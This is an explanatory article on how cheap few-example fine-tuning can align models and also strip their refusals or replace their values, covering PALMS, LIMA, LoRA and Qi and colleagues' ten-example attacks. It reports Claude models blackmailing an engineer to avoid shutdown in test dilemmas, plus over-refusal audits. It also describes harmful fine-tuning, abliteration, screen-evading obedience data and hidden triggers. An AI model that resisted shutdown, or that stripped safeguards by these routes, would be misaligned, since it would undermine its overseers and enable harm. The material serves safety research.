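# How cheap few-example alignment methods can also replace an AI model's values

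## Fine-tuning, refusals, values and open weights

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior depends on its weights, the learned numbers inside it, and a large model has many billions of them. After the model has learned to write, developers adjust its weights further so that it follows instructions and declines requests they judge harmful. Researchers use the term alignment for shaping a model's behavior towards chosen values. Alignment has often taken thousands or millions of training examples, but several research groups have reported that between one and a thousand can be enough. A small team with little money can carry out this few-example alignment.

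The training procedure contains no check on whether the new behaviour is good, so if a university group can cheaply give a model decent values, someone else may be able to give it different ones just as cheaply. The obvious candidates are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Judging how far this worry is justified requires knowing what further training does to a model, and which of several different changes a given experiment has made.

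### Pretraining, imitation and reward

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a vast collection of text through the network, has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The leading models have more than a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells access to training infrastructure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. That knowledge is hard to remove later. Pretraining does not produce a consistent habit of answering or declining questions.

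Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the simplest form the model learns by imitation: someone collects requests, attaches to each the answer they want, and trains the model to produce those answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective like this:

minimise over Δθ:  Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

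θ stands for the weights the model starts with and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. Each example i has a standing instruction sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ, and p is the probability that the changed model writes exactly that answer. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01 and zero for 1. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its penalty is the sum of theirs. Training searches for the change to the weights that makes the supplied answers as likely as possible.

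This formula treats the target answers only as strings to make more probable, and it has no term for whether they are true, kind or lawful. It also includes the starting weights, so an answer that was already fairly probable begins with a small penalty, while an outlandish one begins with a large penalty. The procedure therefore accepts any content, but whether every set of values is equally easy to install is an empirical question.

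Training by imitation requires someone to write the answers, whereas training by reward only requires a person or a machine to grade them. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes how this worked for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Human labelers ranked answers, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and an algorithm then shifted the language model's weights towards answers that the second network scored highly. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation omits the second network. According to *WildTrace* (2026), the trainer supplies triplets of a question, a preferred answer and a less preferred one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the less preferred one.

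Whoever grades a model's answers decides what the model becomes. InstructGPT's graders were about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers, and its developers acknowledged that this group did not represent the people the model would affect. A grader can also reward bad answers. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built one automatic grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones, and ran the same kind of training with both.

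Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. For models of GPT-3's size, Türkoğlu gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for pretraining, 60 for the reward stage and 4.9 for imitation, about 1/740 of the pretraining figure. These figures exclude the cost of collecting human judgments. Fine-tuning still had a large effect, as labelers preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Anyone who starts from finished weights doesn't need to do the pretraining themselves.

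### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes memory as well as computation, because the trainer has to store both the weights and the running records that the training algorithm keeps for each of them. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter.

A network's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the method learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and then uses

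W′ = W + BA

in place of W. The number r, the rank, is tiny compared with d and k. GPT-3's matrices can be 12,288 numbers on a side, so that a square one holds about 151 million numbers, while with r at 4 the two thin matrices hold 98,304 between them. The price is that BA can only express changes along r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs few such directions, and found that one or two could be enough. B starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged, and after training one can add BA into W permanently and end up with a model of ordinary size and speed.

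On GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and shrank the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Later work also stored the frozen weights at lower precision. Türkoğlu reports that a model of 65 billion weights was fine-tuned this way in under 48 gigabytes of memory, roughly what a single workstation graphics card holds. The method's developers did not show that it matched ordinary fine-tuning at that size.

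Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning and found no difference in quality on small and medium datasets. Adapters did worse only when the data exceeded what they could store. In reward training, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. One explanation is that reward training provides less information than a rank-1 adapter can store. About 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, every attempt marked right or wrong, yield about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million adjustable numbers. The experiments covered instruction-following, reasoning and mathematics, so applying the results to values is an inference. Storage seems unlikely to be a problem, since a few hundred example answers are a very small dataset by these standards.

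### Holding the weights and renting the training

Qi and colleagues distinguish two ways to fine-tune a model. People who hold the weights can train the model themselves. Others upload a dataset to the company that holds the weights, which runs the training on its own machines and gives them access to the altered model but not its weights. That company can inspect the data, monitor how customers use the result, and stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, lapsed customers lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI doesn't present this as a safety measure in the notice, but it shows that a company hosting a model can end fine-tuning even for existing customers.

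A growing business of hosted training for open-weight models lies between the two. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service on which customers bring their own data, loss function and rewards, and train models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters without managing the hardware. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises the outcome as "custom models you own". If a provider turned a customer away, the customer could take the same public weights to another provider or train them on their own machine.

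A company loses control of a model once other people hold its weights. Casper and colleagues note that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, and can easily switch off any filter the developer ships with the model. They give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to its previous version after an April 2025 update made it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. By contrast, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

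### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Refusal is a model's trained habit of declining requests its developer judges harmful. Refusal removal is a change that makes the model comply with requests it used to decline. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the same list of harmful requests before and after training. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests across 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had another model grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

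Counting apologies is a poorer measure because a model can decline and then offer tips anyway, as in one reply included in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). That study scores harmful content and compliance separately. A high refusal rate isn't good in itself either, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, therefore counted needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. It found models that rarely gave unsafe answers but refused many harmless requests.

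Value replacement is a wider change, after which the model expresses or acts on different values across many subjects without being asked to. The change should show up in answers to innocent questions, so a list of harmful requests is the wrong test for it. Wang and colleagues gave their models 44 prompts, on subjects from health to political belief, and graded whether the answers showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds the restriction that an answer counts only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. This is sensible because a model trained on reckless financial advice will give reckless answers about money, and that alone is not evidence that its values have been replaced.

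Both tests come from research on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They measure villainous behaviour, so a model that had become a polite, law-abiding propagandist for one party could pass them. Studies of political values therefore need their own test.

Fine-tuning may teach a model a new capability or draw out one left dormant by pretraining, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Türkoğlu describes how reward training, without any worked solutions to copy, raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a competition mathematics test from 15.6% to 77.9%. Capability is measured by the score on a task, but refusals can hide it on dangerous tasks, because a model that declines a question scores nothing on it even if it could answer. Developers who want to know the worst case therefore sometimes use malicious fine-tuning,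 training their own model to be as capable as possible at the harmful task and then testing it.

Capabilities and refusals also respond differently to changes in pretraining data. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent work that removing whole fields of science from the training text builds fairly durable limits into a model, whereas filtering to shape simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. Anyone who wants to restore a missing capability has to supply the knowledge behind it, but a model that lacks reluctance presents no such obstacle.

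Finally, training can make a behaviour appear only when a trigger, such as a certain phrase or context, is present. Running the same tests with and without the trigger would measure its effect, but an outside tester doesn't know the trigger. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results, including Dubiński and colleagues' finding that diluting bad data with other data, or following it with harmless fine-tuning, could hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resembled the training material. A clean result on a general test therefore doesn't rule out misalignment.

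*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) turns much of this into a checklist for an automated auditor. The auditor checks whether the altered model refuses harmful requests and, if it complies, whether its replies are specific enough to do damage. It also checks whether the model gives harmful answers to harmless requests, and whether these stay within one subject or spread. The auditor won't find a trigger this way unless it happens to try it.

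### Three hard cases

By the definitions above, a model that complies with every request but volunteers no opinions has lost its refusals without having its values replaced, since nothing shows unless a user asks. Wang and colleagues tested one such model, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every query after filtering refusals out of its training data. It scored 7% on their misalignment test. The bad answers clustered in a few narrow areas, such as replies to a vulnerable user, and showed no general pattern of malice. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o given the same advice. In these imitation experiments, whether a model had refusals made little difference to how its values changed. In reward training, however, a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini became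 substantially more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart.

In the reverse case, a model's values change but its refusals remain. It might still refuse to discuss weapons but slant every political answer, and an evaluator who tested only harmful requests would pass it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues show one way a model's values can shift without training it to comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned an open-weight model of 27 billion parameters on single false facts about current events, with nothing harmful in the text. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often when its internal activity still strongly favoured the true fact over the false one it had learned to assert. Screening the data would have given little warning, because a standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset and an AI judge scoring for harm flagged even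 less, although both caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial material.

A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. This is at least partial refusal removal, because the definition depends on what the model does, whatever the trainer intended. It is also tampering, which covers any deliberate or accidental change to a model's weights or internal activity that undoes its safeguards. Qi and colleagues reported this effect with ordinary datasets in 2023, and later work supports the finding. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the premise that models often refuse substantially fewer harmful prompts after specialised fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) measured substantial losses after standard adapter training on school mathematics, though they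 were smaller than those after training on harmful data.

Evidence from finished products is harder to interpret because comparing them doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the underlying model. *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety benchmark for finance, medicine and law, found that several specialised models performed worst, especially in law and finance. The legal models often treated an unethical request as an adversarial question from a client and supplied a strategy. They seem to have learned a professional role that leaves no place for refusing, more than to have lost the habit of refusing.

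Fine-tuning can also accidentally make a model refuse more or less often. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusals on 14,000 medical exam questions before and after training models for a warm manner. Refusals fell from 633 to 50 in one Llama model and rose from 60 to 91 in a Mistral model. The counts came from matching stock phrases, and most of the questions were not dangerous, so they measure reticence more than safety. Still, a firm that only wanted a friendlier tone would probably not have expected either result.

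### Is removing refusals already a change of values?

There is good evidence that removing a model's refusals leaves its moral understanding intact. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined several open-weight models for the patterns of activity that accompany moral judgment and refusal. The study compares patterns by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. In OLMo-3, whose developer publishes snapshots from the whole course of training, the moral pattern had practically reached its final pretrained form by the end of pretraining (0.999), and later training only rotated it. The pretrained model had only a weak precursor of the refusal pattern (0.155). At the point where the model commits to a reply, the two patterns were nearly independent (0.10). Deleting the refusal pattern cut refusals on the test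 set from 25% to zero, while the moral-judgment score stayed about the same (0.73, compared with 0.75 before). These results suggest that refusal is a thin layer added late in training.

The results differ between model families, however. In OLMo-3, the decision to refuse drew on little more than a signal that the request was harmful. In a Llama model, it drew on moral content broadly, which fits less well with the idea that refusal is a thin addition. The sample for a Qwen model was too small to settle the question. The idea also depends on what counts as a value, because a model can rate an act as wrong and then help with it. Someone who holds that values are a matter of conduct would say that a model has lost a value when it stops declining to help with a weapon, even if it still rates the act as wrong.

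*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) gives a different reason for answering yes. Abliteration means deleting the refusal pattern from a model's weights. The study compared two models with their abliterated versions on 21,600 weekly forecasts of whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused the task, so there were no refusals to remove. Yet the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in a Gemma model and 7.4 in a Qwen model, and used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions. Their ability to follow the instructions barely changed, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

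Optimism about share prices is far from a moral outlook, though, and the side effects did not form a consistent one, since stated confidence fell in the Gemma model and rose in the Qwen model. Refusal removal seems to disturb a model's dispositions without replacing its values with another identifiable set, so it is not value replacement as defined here. A model without refusals may still differ from the original in other ways.

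### The argument in five premises

The case that cheap alignment means cheap value replacement, and that this is dangerous, rests on five premises.

1. Small data suffices: between one and about a thousand training examples can reshape a model's conduct across many subjects.
2. The procedure is indifferent to content, and installs bad values by the same steps as good ones.
3. Anyone with modest skill and money can apply it to an open-weight model.
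4. No known safeguard stops them.
5. The altered models add real harm.

The first three points, if true, are enough to support the claim about cost. The fourth implies that the problem will last, and the fifth gives a reason to do something about model releases.

Some of the five claims are more open to dispute than others. The second is hard to dispute if it means only that the loss function has no term for goodness, but much less so if it means that all values are equally easy to install. Low-rank adapters and hosted training largely settle the third. On the fourth, Casper and colleagues grant that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous enough. Tamper resistance is still an open question, meaning how much data, computation and skill an attacker needs to undo the safeguards while keeping the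 model useful. The fifth concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools, and it could be false even if the other four are true.

The first premise is the most open to equivocation. An experiment in which a few examples remove a model's refusals is not automatically evidence that a few examples can give it new politics or a new morality. The following sections test the premises, starting with how much alignment a small dataset can produce.

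## Aligning a model with a small number of examples

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI set out to change how GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive subjects. GPT-3 had learned from web pages, books and Wikipedia, and it often wrote prejudiced or abusive text. Solaiman and Dennison reasoned that different societies and applications would want different norms, and that nobody could train a new model from scratch for each, so they wanted a method that many groups could afford.

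### PALMS and its 80 answers

In the first step of PALMS, Solaiman and Dennison picked eight categories from a long list of sensitive subjects. For each, they wrote a short statement of the position they wanted the model to take, drawing on US law and international human rights law. For example, they wanted the model to give nonpartisan answers about politics unless human rights or the law were at stake and, in the category of human characteristics, to treat beauty and likeability as subjective.

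The researchers then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy, and only ten, including "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed categories in which the model had first done badly. A professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words in an encyclopedic style, working from an outline of the desired position for each of the ten targeted questions. The researchers checked the other answers against their position statements and edited them where necessary. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two passes through the dataset, evaluated the model, and used its weak answers to revise the dataset once.

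The researchers tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Well-written text might improve a model regardless of what the text says, so they also trained control models on 100 neutral snippets from books and Wikipedia. Every model answered 40 new questions, five per category. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position. The average ratings for the largest model were as follows.

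| Category | Original GPT-3 | After PALMS |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The mean rating across categories rose from about 2.9 to 3.9, but the gains were uneven, and the rating for terrorism hardly changed. In one example of a large gain, the original model answered a question about how to treat cancer by recommending a diet and disparaging oncologists' training, while the fine-tuned model told the user to see a doctor and listed the usual treatments.

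An automatic toxicity scorer, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a text offensive, gave similar results. The fine-tuned models scored lower than the originals at every size, with the control models in between, so good prose explains only part of the improvement. Both measures showed the largest effect in the largest models. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that ever larger models should therefore need fewer examples, but this is an extrapolation, because they gave every model the same 80 texts.

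Capability fell only slightly. On 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge, the largest drop was about two percentage points, in six-digit addition, and scores on six tests rose slightly.

The PALMS answers amount to between one part in 70 million and one part in 8 million of GPT-3's pretraining text. Eighty answers of 40 to 340 words contain 3,200 to 27,200 words, or about 4,000 to 36,000 tokens at the usual rate of four tokens to three English words. Türkoğlu puts GPT-3's training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 175 billion weights would have read about 300 billion tokens.

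This ratio is a poor measure of the human effort involved. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, but the resulting model wrote substandard and often more biased text, so they hired a professional. The figure of 80 also may not hold for opinions. Early trials on the largest model suggested a minimum of about 60 examples, but those trials tracked such things as punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all. A model may learn the form of an answer faster or more slowly than it takes on an opinion.

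### Could the same method install any values?

PALMS comes closer to showing a change of values than most of the small-data studies that followed, because its raters judged the positions a model took and most of its test questions were new. Of the 40 questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, though all fell within the eight chosen categories. The effect was less consistent when the models had to complete short phrases about gender, religion and race. The fine-tuned models mostly chose more neutral words than the originals, but two of the smaller ones still associated Muslims with terrorism and others showed new biases. These versions of GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so PALMS gave values to models that no developer had yet aligned. It did not test whether the method could overwrite the values of an aligned model.

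Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the fine-tuned model was drawing on similar text in its pretraining data. Because that data was so broad, they wrote, "nearly any position could theoretically be supported" by the same process. They thus raised the worry that their method could replace a model's values, but they did not test it. They trained towards one set of positions and mentioned a dataset of "polar opposite values" only as a comparison for future work.

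They also expected the method to have difficulty with cultures that appear rarely in the pretraining text. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) report in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* that more than 93% of that text was in English, the first language of about 5% of the world's people, and 0.8% was in Spanish. When they gave GPT-3 texts expressing values at odds with mainstream American opinion, its output in some cases shifted those values towards the American ones. If examples work by drawing out what the model already learned in pretraining, some values should be easier to instill than others.

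Solaiman and Dennison wrote that the power to settle universally appropriate behaviour "cannot rest in any one entity". They acknowledged that their own positions reflected an American outlook, shaped by US law and industry priorities. They wanted members of the affected communities to help write such positions, and warned that a single position for a large population could marginalize minorities. But anyone who can write 80 good answers and fine-tune the model can skip that consultation.

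### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Two years later, researchers at Meta and several universities made a more general claim in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reward training. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and how-to articles, and wrote or adapted the other 250 in the uniform style of a helpful assistant.

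"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why a small set of examples might be enough to align a model. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Bard's in 58%. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The rival answers date from April 2023, and every product in the comparison is long out of date. The lasting result is that a thousand careful examples could turn a raw pretrained model into a usable assistant.

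Further experiments on a smaller model suggested that quality and variety mattered more than quantity. Filtering the answers for quality improved rated helpfulness, but making the dataset up to sixteen times larger did not. Adding 30 example conversations to the original thousand examples raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45% to 76% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

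LIMA was weaker on safety. Its thousand training examples included 13 in which the assistant wholly or partly declined a harmful request and explained why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. The 13 examples had therefore given it a tendency to refuse, but not a reliable one. Zhou and colleagues also warn that unlucky sampling or a hostile prompt could easily produce a poor answer, and that writing such examples takes great mental effort.

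Later tests have supported part of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models trained on the LIMA dataset with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific models performed much better on their own tasks. On mathematics, however, an AI judge preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses, even though many of them were wrong. This casts some doubt on the original evidence, which consisted largely of preference judgments, because a model can learn the style of a good assistant from few examples and judges may reward that style.

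*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested a base model that was given only the superficial part of what its aligned version had learned. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the model still fell short of the fully aligned version on mathematics and on a test of truthfulness. The hypothesis therefore seems to hold better for the behavior that safety tests measure than for tasks that depend on knowledge. If safe behavior is a superficial addition, it may also be easy to remove.

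Part of the dispute arose because nobody had defined "superficial" precisely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a measure based on program length. For a task T, a target score s and a pretrained model M, let

C(T, s | M) = length of the shortest program that scores at least s on T with access to M.

The hypothesis is that, for many tasks, this length is far smaller with the model than without it. In experiments with three models on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction-following, programs of a few kilobytes, about as much information as a page or two of plain text, were enough for strong performance.

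The same study examined snapshots from different stages of training. After pretraining alone, strong performance often required a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developer's further training, less than a kilobyte could be enough. Small-data methods applied to a finished open-weight model therefore need little data and compute partly because the developer has already fine-tuned the model as well as pretrained it. None of the three tasks involved values, so the measurements apply to value replacement only by analogy.

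### Getting more out of each example

Several newer methods go beyond imitation by using the example answers to create a reward that can score any number of new answers from the model.

The simplest version needs no separate grader. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, and then score any answer y to a question x by how much more probable that fine-tuning has made it:

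r(x, y) = log [ p_fine-tuned(y | x) / p_pretrained(y | x) ]

The reward is about 2.3 for an answer that fine-tuning has made ten times as probable, and about −2.3 for one it has made a tenth as probable. Reward training then pushes the model further in the direction the examples set, including on questions nobody has written an answer for. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters averaged 21.8 on four benchmarks after pretraining, 30.0 after imitation and 32.4 after reward training. Those runs drew their examples from a collection of 326,000, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show that it works with few examples.

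*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tests a method called PARED with 500 examples. Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the example answers, with separate ones for adults and for children. PARED reduces every answer to eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and another AI model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to use these numbers to distinguish the example answers from those of the model being trained. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to an answer being one of the examples, so answers that resemble the examples more closely get a higher reward. PARED retrains the classifier on the model's latest answers as the model improves.

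The experiment started with a small Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, and an AI judge compared the trained versions with the original. With 500 examples, the model trained by imitation alone won 57.9% of the decided comparisons, and the model trained by imitation followed by PARED won 65.5%. With 4,000 examples, the figures were 79.0% and 85.8%. PARED gets better results from a small dataset, but using eight times as many examples helped much more. This fits poorly with LIMA's finding that quantity hardly matters.

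Like plain imitation, both rewards work regardless of what the examples teach. The formula in Self-Rewarding PPO amplifies whatever the model learned from the examples. PARED includes a harmlessness score, but the example answers determine how its classifier weighs that score.

*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, Self-MOA, which needs no written answers. The researchers applied it to four open-weight models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first removed the models' existing safety training, so that any safe behaviour they later measured would come from Self-MOA. The method repeatedly generates prompts that expose a model's current weaknesses, samples several answers to each, and uses automatic graders to score them for safety and helpfulness. Pairs of better and worse answers become training data, and the model is retrained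 after about every 1,000 pairs.

Compared with the stripped models, Self-MOA improved safety by 41.2% on a collection of hostile prompts and by 35.0% on a broader benchmark, while preserving helpfulness. It also did better on both than training on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs, with as little as an eleventh of the data. That is still more than 6,000 pairs, too many to count as few-example alignment as defined here. The method mainly reduces human labour, and the values come from the graders. The study is also relevant to whether a model's values can be replaced, although the paper does not emphasise this, because one team removed safety training from small models and then put a version of it back into the same models.

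AI agents may also be reducing the human skill needed to design such training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single high-end processor. The agents worked on ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. People chose the scores that the agents worked to raise, so the result depends on having a good measure of the desired behaviour.

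### Does the training carry over?

Few-example alignment is useful only if a model applies what it learns to situations the examples do not cover. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this behavior and compared how well the effects of different kinds of training data generalized to new situations.

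Researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those used to test the model. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly (some 30 million tokens) reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of this data.

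A much smaller and less similar dataset, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, did equally well. In each conversation, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on these conversations also behaved better on a broader automated audit. The result again depended on the quality of the answers. The researchers had Claude revise each one to fit the company's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

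They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, none of them aimed at the test scenarios. A large enough collection reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefits lasted through later reward training. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received that kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

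Even the efficient dataset in these experiments has three million tokens, four times as many as LIMA's training set and at least 80 times as many as that of PALMS. It was also written by a capable model following a detailed account of the desired character. The experiments therefore support the idea that well-chosen data can be as effective as a poorly chosen dataset many times larger, but they do not show that a few hundred examples would have had the same effect.

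Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies the internal workings of models and had recently been investigating real incidents, including cyberattacks on people by AI systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

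The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct form of training generalised poorly, and they reported the advice data and the documents as surprising exceptions. Their evidence comes from controlled comparisons, but they used older models and a limited set of tests, and they say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. Lindsey gives a judgment about what usually happens, informed by more recent models. Together, the two accounts suggest that a small dataset can sometimes change a model's behaviour broadly, but that developers cannot yet rely on it to do so.

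This unreliability is a bigger problem for a developer than for someone who wants to install other values. The developer needs the model to behave well in every situation, including those no tester has imagined. A propagandist may need it to take a particular line on only a few subjects, so it would matter little if the change did not extend to others.

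## Removing refusals with small training sets

LIMA learned some tendency to refuse from only 13 examples. Commercial chat models get far more safety training. In October 2023, Qi and colleagues from three American universities and IBM tested how few examples could undo that training.

### Ten to a hundred harmful examples

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, themselves and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each training example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied with it. The researchers checked by hand that every example was harmful and kept the examples separate from their 330 test requests. The table gives the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the top score.

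| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and removed almost as many refusals as larger training sets did. Llama-2 needed more than ten examples, but using more than 50 had no further effect. Both models complied with requests that were not in their training sets, so they had learned to comply in general, not just to repeat a few answers.

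The low starting rates make the original models look slightly better than they were. Qi and colleagues left out three uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited (tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions) because the original models already complied with most such requests. The test therefore covers only prohibitions that the models had learned to enforce.

A company that trains models for its customers could screen their data for harmful content. To test whether that would be enough, the team wrote ten examples that encouraged obedience but contained nothing harmful. Training on them raised the harmfulness rate from zero to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2. Neither the screening systems the team tried nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the examples. The method was less reliable than training on openly harmful data, though, and one run on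 GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 7.3%.

Somewhat newer models have not proved much more resistant. *RefusalGuard* tested three open-weight models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, after training each on ten harmful examples. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on the two smaller models, and the largest model's refusals collapsed too, although it was more capable.

### Larger models and falling costs

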